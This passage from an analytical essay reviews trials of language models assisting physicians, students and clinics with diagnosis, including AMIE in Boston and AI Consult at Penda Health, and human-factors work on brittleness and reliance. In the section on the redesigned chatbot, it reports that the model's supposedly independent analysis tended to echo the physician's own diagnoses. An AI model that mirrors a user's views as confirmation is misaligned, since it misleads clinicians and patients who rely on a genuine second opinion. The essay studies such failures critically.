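Almost two-thirds of the points were for listing findings. A model can write out the evidence for and against three diseases in seconds, whereas a physician with about ten minutes per case has good reason to note only what matters most. Goh and colleagues scored the cases this way to measure reasoning as well as its result, but GPT-4's 16-point lead therefore doesn't measure how many more diseases it identified. On the final diagnosis alone, physicians with GPT-4 had 1.4 times the odds of a better answer, and the confidence interval (0.7 to 2.8) is consistent with either a useful benefit or some harm.

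The model's score also came from only three runs of the six cases. Its lead over physicians without GPT-4 could be anywhere from 2 to 30 points, so the model probably did better, but we don't know by how much.

### Decisions about tests and treatment

A companion trial, which began one day after the first, had a different result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 92 physicians five cases about what to do next for a patient. One such decision is how to follow up a 2-centimetre lump found by chance on a lung scan. An immediate biopsy may be best for a patient who is unlikely to come back, while repeat scans may suit one who doesn't have long to live.

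Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0 percent, physicians without it scored 35.7 percent, and GPT-4 alone scored 43.7 percent. These scores look low because expert panels gave points for every reasonable answer, and few people would think of them all.

In this trial, physicians who used the model did about as well as the model alone. Both trials used GPT-4 and started at almost the same time, so a newer model can't explain the difference between their results. The physicians with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case than those without it. Goh and colleagues suggest that consulting it made them stop and think about the patient's circumstances.

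The scoring method may also explain the GPT-4 group's higher scores. Wrong answers lost no points, so a physician could gain points by copying a long list from GPT-4 without deciding which items were right. The researchers acknowledge that the group may have scored better "merely through verbosity alone". *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, lists scoring, the task, the available information and the interaction as possible reasons for the contrast between the two trials.

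### The same six cases with a redesigned chatbot

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) changed how the chatbot worked with the physician. It reused the six diagnostic cases and the 19-point scoring from the first trial, and several of the same researchers ran it. They gave a version of GPT-4 standing instructions to analyse each case, compare its conclusions with the physician's, point out where the two disagreed, and criticise every diagnosis that either had listed. A facilitator showed the 70 physicians how to paste in the case, so they didn't have to write their own prompt.

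The physicians who saw the model's output before answering scored 85 percent on average. Those who answered first and then consulted the model scored 82 percent. Physicians with only conventional sources scored 75 percent, and the model alone scored 87 percent. The model's lead over the physicians who used it was not statistically significant, nor was the difference between the two groups who used it.

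The trial had no separate control group. The 75 percent comes from the first answers of the second-opinion group, who may have tried less hard because they knew they could revise. But their score was close to the 74 percent of the control group in the earlier trial, so any drop in effort probably made little difference.

The model alone did no better than in 2023, but the physicians who used it did better. Everett and colleagues conclude that the redesign, not a better model, produced the gain. This is plausible, but the physicians were also more used to chatbots. About 39 percent of them used generative AI every week, compared with 12 percent of the GPT-4 group in the first trial. Pasting in the full case may also have improved the model's replies, in which case part of the gain came from better replies rather than from physicians making more use of them. To separate these effects, researchers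 would have to randomly assign physicians to the ordinary chatbot or the redesigned one, with the same case pasted into both.

When physicians consulted the redesigned chatbot second, their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12.

The model also tended to repeat what the physician had already said, even though its instructions were to analyse the case before considering the physician's views. In a sample of 58 cases, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physicians' initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it had seen them, but only 3 percent of the time when it hadn't. A physician who asks for a second opinion in this way may get their own opinion back and take the agreement as confirmation.

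### Students who did better than the model

In the trials so far, people with a model never clearly outperformed the model alone. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception. In the study, 68 medical students in Germany diagnosed three written cases. Students with ChatGPT-4o put the correct diagnosis first 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those with only other sources. The model's own first suggestion was correct 71.6 percent of the time. The students had to use a standard prompt and enter the complete case, and redo it if they left anything out, so missing facts can't explain any of the model's errors.

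The students' small lead over the model came entirely from one case, a 20-year-old woman with four months of symptoms. The correct diagnosis was rheumatoid arthritis, but the model usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, which by definition begins before age 16. The model was right in only 6 of the 34 consultations about her, while 18 of the 34 students gave the right final answer. On the other two cases, the published percentages imply that the model was right 67 times out of 68 and the students 61 times.

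The model also reduced students' accuracy most in that case. The number of students with the right diagnosis fell from 25 of 34 before consulting the model to 18 afterwards, while the number who chose juvenile arthritis rose from 1 to 13. Two students avoided the mistake by asking the model about the age limit for the juvenile disease. This error looks like brittleness, since the model had the whole case and most students had diagnosed it correctly on their own.

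Roemer and colleagues measured how often misusing advice led to a wrong answer. Accepting wrong advice (over-reliance) did so in 8 of the 29 instances of wrong advice, and rejecting correct advice (under-reliance) did so in 8 of the 73 instances of correct advice. The over-reliance figure seems low, given that 13 students settled on the juvenile disease as their diagnosis. It probably counts only those who gave up a correct diagnosis.

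Before the students used ChatGPT, the more confident they were, the more often they were right. Afterwards they were more confident on average, but their confidence no longer predicted whether they were right.

The overall benefit may not extend to practising doctors or to other cases. Students had a lot to gain from help with rare diseases, and nobody in the control group recognised the first one, an inflammation of the blood vessels. The cases also came from a public teaching website, so the model may have seen them in training.

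### Following good advice and resisting bad advice

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, examined in more detail whether physicians follow advice. They gave 16 multiple-choice questions to each of 46 physicians who work in dermatology. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that finds passages in medical guidelines and a textbook and passes them to a language model. CORA also showed the passages it cited. The physicians judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

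Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Out of 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

To see how well the physicians used the advice, Chanda and colleagues calculated two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often physicians adopted correct advice when they had been wrong:

wrong answers changed to CORA's correct answer ÷ cases in which the physician was wrong and CORA was right = 110 ÷ 171 = 64.3%

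Relative self-reliance is how often they resisted wrong advice when they had been right:

correct answers kept ÷ cases in which the physician was right and CORA was wrong = 31 ÷ 48 = 64.6%

An ideal user would score 100 percent on both measures. Someone who always followed the model would score 100 percent on the first and zero on the second, and someone who always ignored it would do the reverse. These physicians failed to adopt correct advice in just over a third of the cases where it would have helped, and gave in to wrong advice in just over a third of the cases where it could hurt. These shares can't be compared with those of Roemer and colleagues, who also counted cases where the student had agreed with the model from the start.

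Both rates differed greatly depending on whether the physicians thought that a citation supported CORA's answer.

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice after a wrong answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept a correct answer despite wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The physicians were sensible to take citations seriously, because CORA was right on 92.9 percent of the questions where most raters found a supportive citation and on 65.8 percent of the others. But a passage can discuss the right disease and the right drug without containing the fact that settles the question. Physicians who mistook such a passage for proof usually gave up a correct answer.

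We can't conclude that the citations caused all of this difference. The physicians rated the cited passages after seeing CORA's answer, and someone who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely to rate a passage as supportive. The researchers told them to judge the passages separately from the answer, but that may not have prevented this bias. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, and the figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that varies the answer's correctness and the citation's quality independently.

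### How reliable does the model have to be?

If a developer makes advice more persuasive, users will adopt more of it, including the wrong advice. Whether this helps depends on how often the model is right when it disagrees with the user. Write q for the model's share of correct answers among cases in which exactly one of the two is right, A for the share of its correct advice that the user adopts, and B for the share of its wrong advice that the user adopts. Then

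net gain = q × A − (1 − q) × B

In the terms used above, A is relative AI reliance and B is 100 percent minus relative self-reliance.

In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, either the physician or the model is right, but not both. A trusting physician adopts 75 percent of the model's correct answers and 65 percent of its wrong ones, roughly as Chanda's physicians did when a citation seemed supportive. A sceptical physician adopts 35 percent of the correct answers and 10 percent of the wrong ones, roughly as Chanda's physicians did when no citation seemed supportive.

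| Model right in | Physician | Errors corrected | Correct answers lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 cases | Trusting | 60 | 13 | +47 |
| 80 of 100 cases | Sceptical | 28 | 2 | +26 |
| 40 of 100 cases | Trusting | 30 | 39 | −9 |
| 40 of 100 cases | Sceptical | 14 | 6 | +8 |

With the better model, the trusting physician gains far more than the sceptical one. The sceptical physician still benefits from the weaker model, but the trusting physician would do better without it. The two do equally well when the model is right in about 58 of the 100 cases.

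CORA was well above that level, at 171 of 219 cases, or 78 percent. If the physicians had adopted its answer every time, 87.5 percent of their final answers would have been right instead of 82.6 percent. Their caution therefore caused more errors than it prevented, even though they also accepted too much wrong advice. The opposite was true for the students with the 20-year-old patient, because the model was usually wrong and most of them had been right.

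The value of q depends on the user as well as the model. If they are equally accurate, the model is right in half of the cases where only one of them is right. A student may therefore benefit from trusting a model that a specialist should doubt, and a developer needs to know who will read the advice and how often it is wrong before deciding how persuasive to make it. More persuasive wording would probably have helped the lay users in the Oxford study name the right condition, but it would have helped them less in choosing a healthcare service, because the models' own advice on that was often wrong.

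### Changing how much physicians trust the model

Experts can also trust a model too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists in which an AI system that reads chest X-rays was more accurate than 78 percent of them by one measure. Seeing the system's output didn't improve the radiologists' average accuracy. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, whose team ran the study, attributes this to "automation neglect", meaning that they gave the output too little weight. He proposes that the AI read the cases it is confident about and that clinicians read the rest, seeing its output only when they are unsure.

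This would reduce both kinds of error if the system's confidence reliably indicated its accuracy. When it doesn't, users can do worse than they would without help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice helped greatly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a study of radiology cases, found that the format of GPT-4's explanations affected the results of the physicians who used it. Training physicians to use AI may also help, though the evidence is mixed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, which tested suggestions shown while physicians were still questioning the patient, found signs of over-reliance and cites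 other recent work as suggesting that the benefits may be greater with such training. But Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which flawed suggestions from a language model lowered the accuracy of physicians who had received it.

On average across many studies, clinicians do better with a language model than without one. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, summarise recent meta-analyses that found this for several measures of diagnosis. The size of the benefit varied, however, and studies with favourable results may have been more likely to be published.

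In a 2026 article summarised by epocrates, a medical reference service, Emanuel and colleagues say AI alone will probably soon outperform both physicians and AI under physicians' control at five cognitive medical tasks. Chanda's figures give this some support, since blindly following CORA would have produced more correct answers than the physicians' own judgment did. But those figures cover only multiple-choice questions for which CORA had rated the evidence it found as sufficient. If the 34 students had blindly followed ChatGPT on the 20-year-old's arthritis, only 6 would have been right, instead of 18.

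## Two systems used in working clinics

In tests with simulated patients, a better-organised interview recovered some of GPT-4o's lost accuracy. Two systems built for clinics and used with real patients change different steps between symptom and action. Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviews patients by text before they see a doctor. AI Consult, which the clinic network Penda Health uses in Nairobi, reads the clinician's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes, but never talks to patients.

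| Step | AMIE | AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What the person knows | Unchanged | A clinician adds an examination and tests |
| 2. What the person says | The patient's own typed words, which AMIE sums up for the patient to correct | A clinician's notes replace the patient's words |
| 3. What the model asks | Questions chosen to fill gaps in the history | The clinician asks, and the tool can point out missing facts |
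| 4. What the model infers | A general-purpose model keeps a running list of diagnoses | A general-purpose model checks the notes, with local guidelines in its instructions |
| 5. How the model words its advice | Possible diagnoses to discuss with a doctor | A green, yellow or red signal with a short reason |
| 6. What the person does | The patient already has an appointment, and a doctor decides | A clinician decides, for a time with coaching |

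### How AMIE takes a history

*Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Saab, Freyberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced AMIE, a language model optimised for diagnostic conversations. According to NDTV's *Google AI Medical Assistant Shows Doctor-Level Diagnostic Reasoning*, it was trained in simulated consultations in which models played both doctor and patient. In later tests with actors as patients, its diagnoses were at least as good as those of primary care physicians. The tests favoured AMIE because the physicians had to consult by typing, which they rarely do in practice.

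The version of AMIE that met real patients was built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, without any further medical training. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), some of whom had also run the emergency department study of o1, describe it in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. They focused their engineering on the interview. AMIE kept a summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses and a list of missing facts, and used these to choose its questions. It then tried to tell the remaining diagnoses apart and checked its summary with the patient before suggesting anything. After 50 conversations, the team switched to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model behind the Wayfinding AI, because replies had become too slow.

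AMIE's results in the clinic therefore show what a general-purpose model can do without special medical training, given a carefully organised interview and a doctor watching.

### Ninety-eight patients in Boston

Between April and November 2025, 100 patients with an urgent care appointment at a Boston primary care practice chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. Two missed the appointment, leaving 98 for the analysis. The patient's doctor received the transcript and a summary. Eight weeks later, three physicians worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record.

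AMIE listed that diagnosis, or one very close to it, among its first seven suggestions for 90 percent of patients, among its first three for 75 percent, and first for 56 percent.

Unlike the Oxford participants, these people described their own complaints in their own words. A model that worked well only with tidy clinical prose should have done badly, so the result counts against the strongest version of the brittleness explanation. It is harder to say whether AMIE did better than an ordinary chatbot, because the Oxford models mentioned a relevant condition less often but were older and suggested far fewer conditions.

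The 90 percent may also be too high. For 52 of the 98 patients, a clinician made the final diagnosis without a confirming test, and AMIE may have influenced some of those diagnoses. The doctors could read its suggestions before the appointment, and they did so in 44 of the 60 visits for which they returned a survey. In 25 of those 44, they thought the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did, although NDTV reported that AMIE did not affect clinical decisions. If a doctor adopted AMIE's suggestion and the symptoms then went away, AMIE would count as correct. Accuracy was somewhat lower for the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed, though the difference was not significant.

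Physicians also compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the patients' doctors, without knowing which came from AMIE. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The doctors had more information than AMIE because they had examined the patients and could read both the patients' records and AMIE's transcript.

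### When more questions didn't help

The physicians who reviewed the transcripts rarely found fault with AMIE's history-taking. They judged its coverage of past medical history inadequate in two cases, family history in four and medication history in one. AMIE seems to have asked what a doctor would ask, which ordinary chatbots often failed to do in the Oxford trial.

But AMIE's questions did not fix conversations that had begun badly. Brodeur and colleagues examined its working list of diagnoses after each turn. In conversations that ended with the right diagnosis, the list was already much more accurate after the first turn than in the others, and it improved as AMIE learned more. In the others the list did not improve, although AMIE grew more confident in both groups. The researchers compare this to premature closure, in which a doctor settles on a diagnosis too early. GPT-4o showed a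 similar weakness with simulated patients when it began comparing diagnoses too soon.

If that is what happened, the fault was in AMIE's reasoning, and a more forthcoming patient would not have corrected it. Some of these patients may have had illnesses that need an examination or a test to diagnose. Typing can also lose information that a doctor would notice in the room. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* acknowledges that diagnostic information is lost when patients have to describe physical symptoms in writing. The clinic study can't separate these causes, because nobody tested whether the model would have found the diagnosis if given the patients' full records.

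### What the clinic did for the patients

A physician watched every chat live and was ready to stop it if the patient seemed at risk of harm, became very distressed or asked to end it. No chat had to be stopped. After each one, the physician talked to the patient and corrected any errors.

The March 2026 preprint reports three such interventions. In one, the physician asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency. In another, the physician explained when to seek emergency care, and in the third, the physician corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. *The Lancet* published the study in October 2026, and TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* gives higher numbers from that version, with one invented statement and clinical clarifications in five cases. Interventions were few in both versions, but at least two concerned emergencies, where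 a mistake could matter most.

The study hardly tested AMIE on disposition, the task on which models did worst in the Oxford trial. Clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care, and everyone who took part had an appointment, so no patient had to decide whether to seek help.

AMIE's patients also didn't have to choose the right condition from its list. The clinic passed the list to a doctor, so we don't know whether the patients would have chosen any better than the Oxford participants. One reason to doubt it is that fewer than half of the patients thought AMIE seemed honest and trustworthy. Another is that one clinician rated a chat as somewhat harmful because the mention of lymphoma might have made the patient anxious, according to Libnanews' *AMIE*.

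The study took place at one hospital's practice, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for it. Patients needed a laptop or desktop computer and knew that a physician was watching. The researchers excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints. The study also had no comparison group, which matters more than these other limits for choosing between the two explanations. Randomly assigning patients to AMIE or to unmodified Gemini, with the same supervision, would show how much the organised interview contributes. Google has begun a randomised study with the healthcare provider Included Health, announced in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. If that study compares AMIE only with usual care, it could show that AMIE helps patients but not that its way of asking questions is the reason.

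### GPT-4o behind a clinician's notes

AI Consult uses GPT-4o, one of the models in the Oxford trial. Its users at Penda are clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship. Whenever a clinical officer finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis, GPT-4o checks it and shows green, yellow or red. Green means no concern, and yellow means there is advice the clinician may open. The clinician must acknowledge a red warning before continuing, but can still disregard it.

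*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on the tool's introduction in 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Penda had randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic to receive the tool. The two groups saw 39,579 patients in total (the abstract gives 39,849, apparently an error). Independent physicians who did not know about the tool rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

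Clinicians with AI Consult made fewer errors of all four kinds. The table shows the reduction compared with clinicians without it, for the first month and for the seven weeks when Penda actively encouraged its use.

| Type of error | First month | With active support |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

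The first-month reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were not statistically significant. In the second period, the published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35 to 29 percent of visits, and treatment errors from about 57 to 49 percent.

This success fits both explanations, as would any good result with clinicians in place of lay users. The tool also affected the information clinicians gathered, because it could warn them that vital signs or part of the history were missing. This may be why history-taking improved most. But some of that improvement may be in the notes rather than the care, because the raters saw only the written record and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes.

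GPT-4o also missed problems in the information it had. The physicians still found a diagnostic error in 20.5 percent of visits where its last signal on the diagnosis was green, and a treatment error in 33.6 percent of visits where its last signal on treatment was green. Its signals on the choice of tests didn't help identify errors, since the physicians found them in about 30 percent of visits whatever the colour. These misses can't be blamed on a vague patient, but they are weak evidence of brittleness because two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether there was an error.

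### Switching the tool on and helping people use it

AI Consult also ran silently for clinicians who didn't have it, so Penda could count the warnings they would have seen. At the start, 35 to 40 percent of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved. Switching the tool on alone made almost no difference to how often clinicians dealt with the problems it found.

Penda then appointed respected colleagues in each clinic to explain the tool and coach others. Penda also showed clinicians how often they left red warnings unresolved and how they compared with their peers, and praised those who used the tool well. The share of visits ending with a red warning fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 percent among those without it.

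This is good evidence that even clinicians can fail to use correct advice. The tool ran on GPT-4o throughout, so a better model can't explain the change. We can't credit all of it to coaching, because Penda also fixed problems with the tool during the first month. Warnings had often arrived too late to be useful, so engineers cut the average delay to under three seconds. The team also rewrote the model's instructions to stop it requesting tests the clinics didn't have. Clinicians also had time to get used to the tool. The margins of error for the two periods overlap, so the larger reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors could partly be due to chance.

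One death in that first month shows how much may depend on whether warnings reach the clinician. An infant came in with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen, and AI Consult issued several red warnings recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Red warnings did not yet appear reliably on the screen, and Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician had seen them.

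OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for this study, selected the physicians who rated the notes, and took part in the analysis.

### A randomised trial without the coaching

A more independent trial at Penda began four days after that study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in designing or analyzing the trial.

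Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 percent of 4,654 whose clinicians did not. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and harm from a missed diagnosis. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

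Expert reviewers did give higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool. NIHR Birmingham BRC, a research centre where some of the trial's authors work, based the headline of *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) on this secondary result.

The reviewers also examined 1,000 red warnings. They judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92 percent of cases, but clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5 percent and partly in another 57.3 percent. In 716 cases, the reviewers considered the clinician's decision about the advice unjustified. GPT-4o could evidently give sensible advice from real and often hurried notes, but much of that advice had limited effect. The result does not cover problems that GPT-4o failed to flag, and appropriate advice can make little difference to a patient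 who would have recovered anyway.

Clinicians in this trial received no incentives to use the tool, and Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that uneven use may have reduced its effect. The earlier study doesn't show that Penda's coaching would have improved patients' health, because patients' own reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly there either, and about 60 percent of patients gave no report. Some clinicians in the trial's control group had probably used AI Consult a few weeks before, and may have kept habits they learned from it. To measure what coaching adds, Penda would have to give the tool to every clinician and randomly assign only the coaching.

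## What each explanation implies for claims that general-purpose models are robust

Both admirers and sceptics of general-purpose models could cite the randomised trial of AI Consult, which used GPT-4o. Reviewers judged most of the tool's warnings sound, but patients' treatment did not clearly fail less often with it. Both sides would be right, because whether the warnings are sound is a separate question from whether patients do better.

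### Robust answers and robust help

The generalist robustness claim is that general-purpose models, unlike narrow automation, do not fail abruptly outside the conditions their developers built or tested them for. This can mean that the model gives good answers across varied inputs ("robust answers") or that people who rely on the model do well across varied conditions ("robust help").

To state the claim about answers precisely, write m(c) for how often the model is right under condition c, and h(c) for how often a competent practitioner is right under the same condition. Let a be a familiar condition, such as a tidy vignette, and b a new one, such as a message from a worried parent. The answers are robust if m(a) is high and

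m(a) − m(b) is not much larger than h(a) − h(b).

The comparison with a practitioner excuses the model when the new input is harder for everyone.

For robust help, write w(c) for how often people decide correctly with the model, and u(c) for how often they would do so with whatever they would otherwise use. The help is robust if

w(c) ≥ u(c)

under every condition that the claim covers. A person without a chatbot still has a search engine, a relative or a doctor's telephone number, so a claim about help has to compare the chatbot with those. In the Oxford trial, the control group was more likely than the chatbot users to name a relevant condition.

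If a model is brittle, its answers aren't robust. Its help to users may not be robust either, unless they catch its errors. Some do, as about half the German students did in the case of the young woman with arthritis. If the interaction fails, the model's help isn't robust, but its answers may still be, at least when the inputs are complete. A model that does poorly at a task in every setting, as the Oxford models did at triage, doesn't give robust answers even though it isn't brittle.

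### The person and the machine as one unit

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long argued that designers should judge the person and the machine together. Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, argued this by analysing a hypothetical computer consultant of a kind that developers were then building. The user starts a session, the machine determines which facts the user supplies, and it offers a solution. The user may ask for an explanation and then accepts or overrides the solution. The designers call the machine a success if its solutions are usually correct.

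Woods objected that this reduces the user to gathering data and filtering out bad solutions, with little help in filtering, so the pair may do worse than the machine alone. He proposed that the pair should do better than either could alone. GPT-4 and the physicians in the first trial by Goh and colleagues did not meet that standard, because the model alone outscored the physicians who used it by 16 points. A chatbot can provide robust help without meeting this standard, though. A patient who decides better with a chatbot than with a search engine has benefited, even if the chatbot would have done better still with the full facts.

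Woods supported his argument with studies of human advisers helping people use a university's computers. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser asked for specific information, thought about it and gave a solution with little explanation. This usually solved a problem, but often a narrower one than the user had. In the better sessions, an experienced user and a specialist shared control and worked out together what the problem was. Patients know their symptoms and circumstances but often not which of them matter, so they may need the machine to lead the questioning more than expert users do.

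Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians using an expert system for fault-finding rather than a hypothetical consultant. Designers who know that a system is fallible usually leave the final decision to a person. To see how well this works, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, tested three designs of a flight-planning tool with 27 airline dispatchers and 30 pilots. Recommendations that the computer made early in a person's own evaluation of the problem affected how they assessed the situation and compared the alternatives. If the tool's brittleness had produced a poor recommendation, it could strongly influence them to make a poor decision.

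Both explanations apply in this experiment, because the tool makes the error and the way it presents its advice makes the person less likely to correct it. Something similar happened to the German students. After they consulted the model, seven fewer of them had the right diagnosis for the woman with arthritis. In Everett and colleagues' trial of the redesigned chatbot, the order made little difference, perhaps because the model was usually right.

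Smith and colleagues also say that brittleness can arise when designers fail to anticipate every scenario, deliberately simplify the task, misjudge how the system will behave, or make mistakes in building it. The claim that general-purpose models are robust is most plausible for the first two causes, because designers don't have to specify in advance every situation a language model can discuss. Misjudging the system's behaviour may be a greater danger with language models than with flight-planning tools, since nobody wrote the rules that produce a language model's answers.

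### How much a better model would help

A simple model of the exchange shows why the explanations lead to different forecasts. Let e be the chance that the model gets the facts it needs, m the chance that it reaches the right answer from them, and t the chance that the user then acts on that answer. If the user can't succeed any other way, the chance of a correct decision is

s = e × m × t.

Suppose the interaction is weak, with e = 0.7, m = 0.95 and t = 0.5. People then decide correctly 33 percent of the time, and a model that never erred would raise this only to 35 percent. Raising t to 0.8 instead would bring it to 53 percent. But if the model is brittle, with m = 0.6 and e and t both at 0.95, people decide correctly 54 percent of the time, and raising m to 0.9 would bring this to 81 percent. These numbers are invented, and real users sometimes already know the answer. Still, a developer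 who misjudges which value is low could spend a lot for almost no benefit.

A better model may also change how people use it, since users get less practice at catching errors when errors are rarer. Woods asked how much expertise someone needs to recognise a wrong solution, and whether they would keep that expertise once the machine did most of the work. He wrote in 1985 that very little was known about how well people filter another decision-maker's solutions. The dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues gives some evidence, since physicians who were right before seeing wrong advice resisted it only about 65 percent of the time.

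*No AI Is an Island* (Johnson and Vera, 2019) goes further and argues that the more intelligent a system is, the more collaborative skill it needs. This is plausible if people bring harder questions to a more capable model, because they will be less able to check its answers. But developers can also train a model to ask better questions and explain its answers better. "Better models" would then improve e and t as well as m, so the forecast depends on which kind of improvement developers make.

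A rise in accuracy can also leave the advice no more useful. Woods discusses research on automated monitors that alert a human operator. It found that a monitor's output quickly loses value as evidence if the monitor is biased towards or against reporting an event, even when it detects the event well. Suppose that half the people who consult a chatbot need a doctor, and that it refers 98 percent of those who do and 90 percent of those who don't. Someone it refers then has a 52 percent chance of needing a doctor, compared with 50 percent before they asked. Several of the ChatGPT models that Kopka and colleagues tested were close to this, because they never recommended self-care when it was appropriate.

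### Remedies

| Remedy | If the model is brittle | If the interaction fails |
|---|---|---|
| More training | Helps if it includes untidy messages and cases that break familiar patterns | Helps if it teaches the model to hold a consultation; more medical knowledge adds little |
| More questions | Supplies more facts, but the model may still misread them | Recovers missing facts, if the model asks the right questions |
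| A better interface | Can't correct the answer, but can show users what it is based on | Makes the main recommendation easier to find and understand |
| Instructions for users | Help if people learn to describe symptoms in words the model handles well | Help people include the right facts, but not choose among several suggestions |

In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argue that users must be able to see what an automated system is doing and will do next, and to redirect it when they see a need. A better interface for a medical chatbot could show which conditions it has not ruled out and which facts it lacks. The person could then correct it before it gave advice, much as AMIE's patients could correct its summary.

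Such a display would help most with interaction failure. If the model is brittle, the list it shows might look convincing but omit the right disease. The user could correct a wrong fact but would probably not notice a missing diagnosis.

Instructing users is the easiest remedy, but someone who doesn't know that the location of their pain matters can't follow a general instruction to mention everything important. A short checklist might work better, although it would make the chatbot more like a symptom checker.

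### Who is responsible for a failure?

If the model is brittle, blame tends to fall on the developer, who chose how to train and test it. When the interaction fails instead, it is tempting to blame the user. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) opens with a parable about this temptation. An operator must enter one number when a screen flashes A and another when it flashes B. One day he enters the wrong number, and the machine blows up. Many people conclude that the operator's error fully explains the accident. Others blame the managers and designers who created the conditions for it, and the designers answer that they didn't know what the consequences would be.

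Woods and colleagues treat such an error as a symptom and the start of an investigation. They argue that blaming it on a person or organisation is a social and psychological process, not an objective technical one. *Perspectives on Human Error* lists common responses to accidents, such as urging other practitioners to try harder and adding procedures or automation. Telling patients to write better prompts is the same kind of response.

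The designers' defence in the parable is partly reasonable, because a company can't foresee every misunderstanding before people use its product. The defence is weaker once researchers have published how users go wrong, as Bean and colleagues did with the Oxford conversations. The organisation that installs a model may also be responsible. At Penda, red warnings did not at first appear reliably on the screen, and neither GPT-4o's knowledge nor the clinician's judgment could make up for that.

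Woods also describes a "responsibility-authority double bind". The user is responsible for the outcome and can in principle override the machine, but in practice can only accept or reject its solution. Some users will then reject everything, while others will stop exercising judgment because the consequences of wrongly overriding the machine would be too serious. Patients are in a worse position than professionals because they have less knowledge to judge the advice with. When the new mother in the Oxford trial first asked for urgent help, the model's reply included a disclaimer that, as a chatbot, it couldn't give medical advice, and then mentioned angina and heart attacks. Such a disclaimer leaves her responsible for the outcome without helping her judge the warning.

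### Is a poor consultation a failure of competence?

The tests with simulated patients showed that a poor interview can count as both brittleness and interaction failure. One argument extends this to the whole consultation. Competent clinicians ask for missing facts and explain their conclusions, so a model that does neither lacks part of clinical competence, even if it can diagnose from complete notes. If this is right, interaction failure is evidence against the claim that a model's answers are robust, as well as the claim that its help is.

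Patients seem to share this view of competence. Amelung and colleagues cite research in which patients asked to describe a good doctor emphasised communication. The Oxford models often left users to judge how urgent their situation was and manage their own alarm. In the conversation about stomach pain after big meals, the model returned an empty reply after the user agreed to try its suggestions. She then had to bring up seeing a GP herself.

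But doctors also see patients who withhold facts or ignore clear advice, so not every loss of accuracy in conversation shows incompetence. The fair test is whether a competent clinician would have recovered the loss with the same person. Amelung and colleagues acknowledge that they had no doctors for comparison. Researchers could rerun the Oxford trial with an added group in which a doctor replaces the chatbot and types in the same chat window. Any advantage for that group over the chatbot users would measure how much a competent clinician can recover. The remaining errors couldn't be attributed to the model on this argument.

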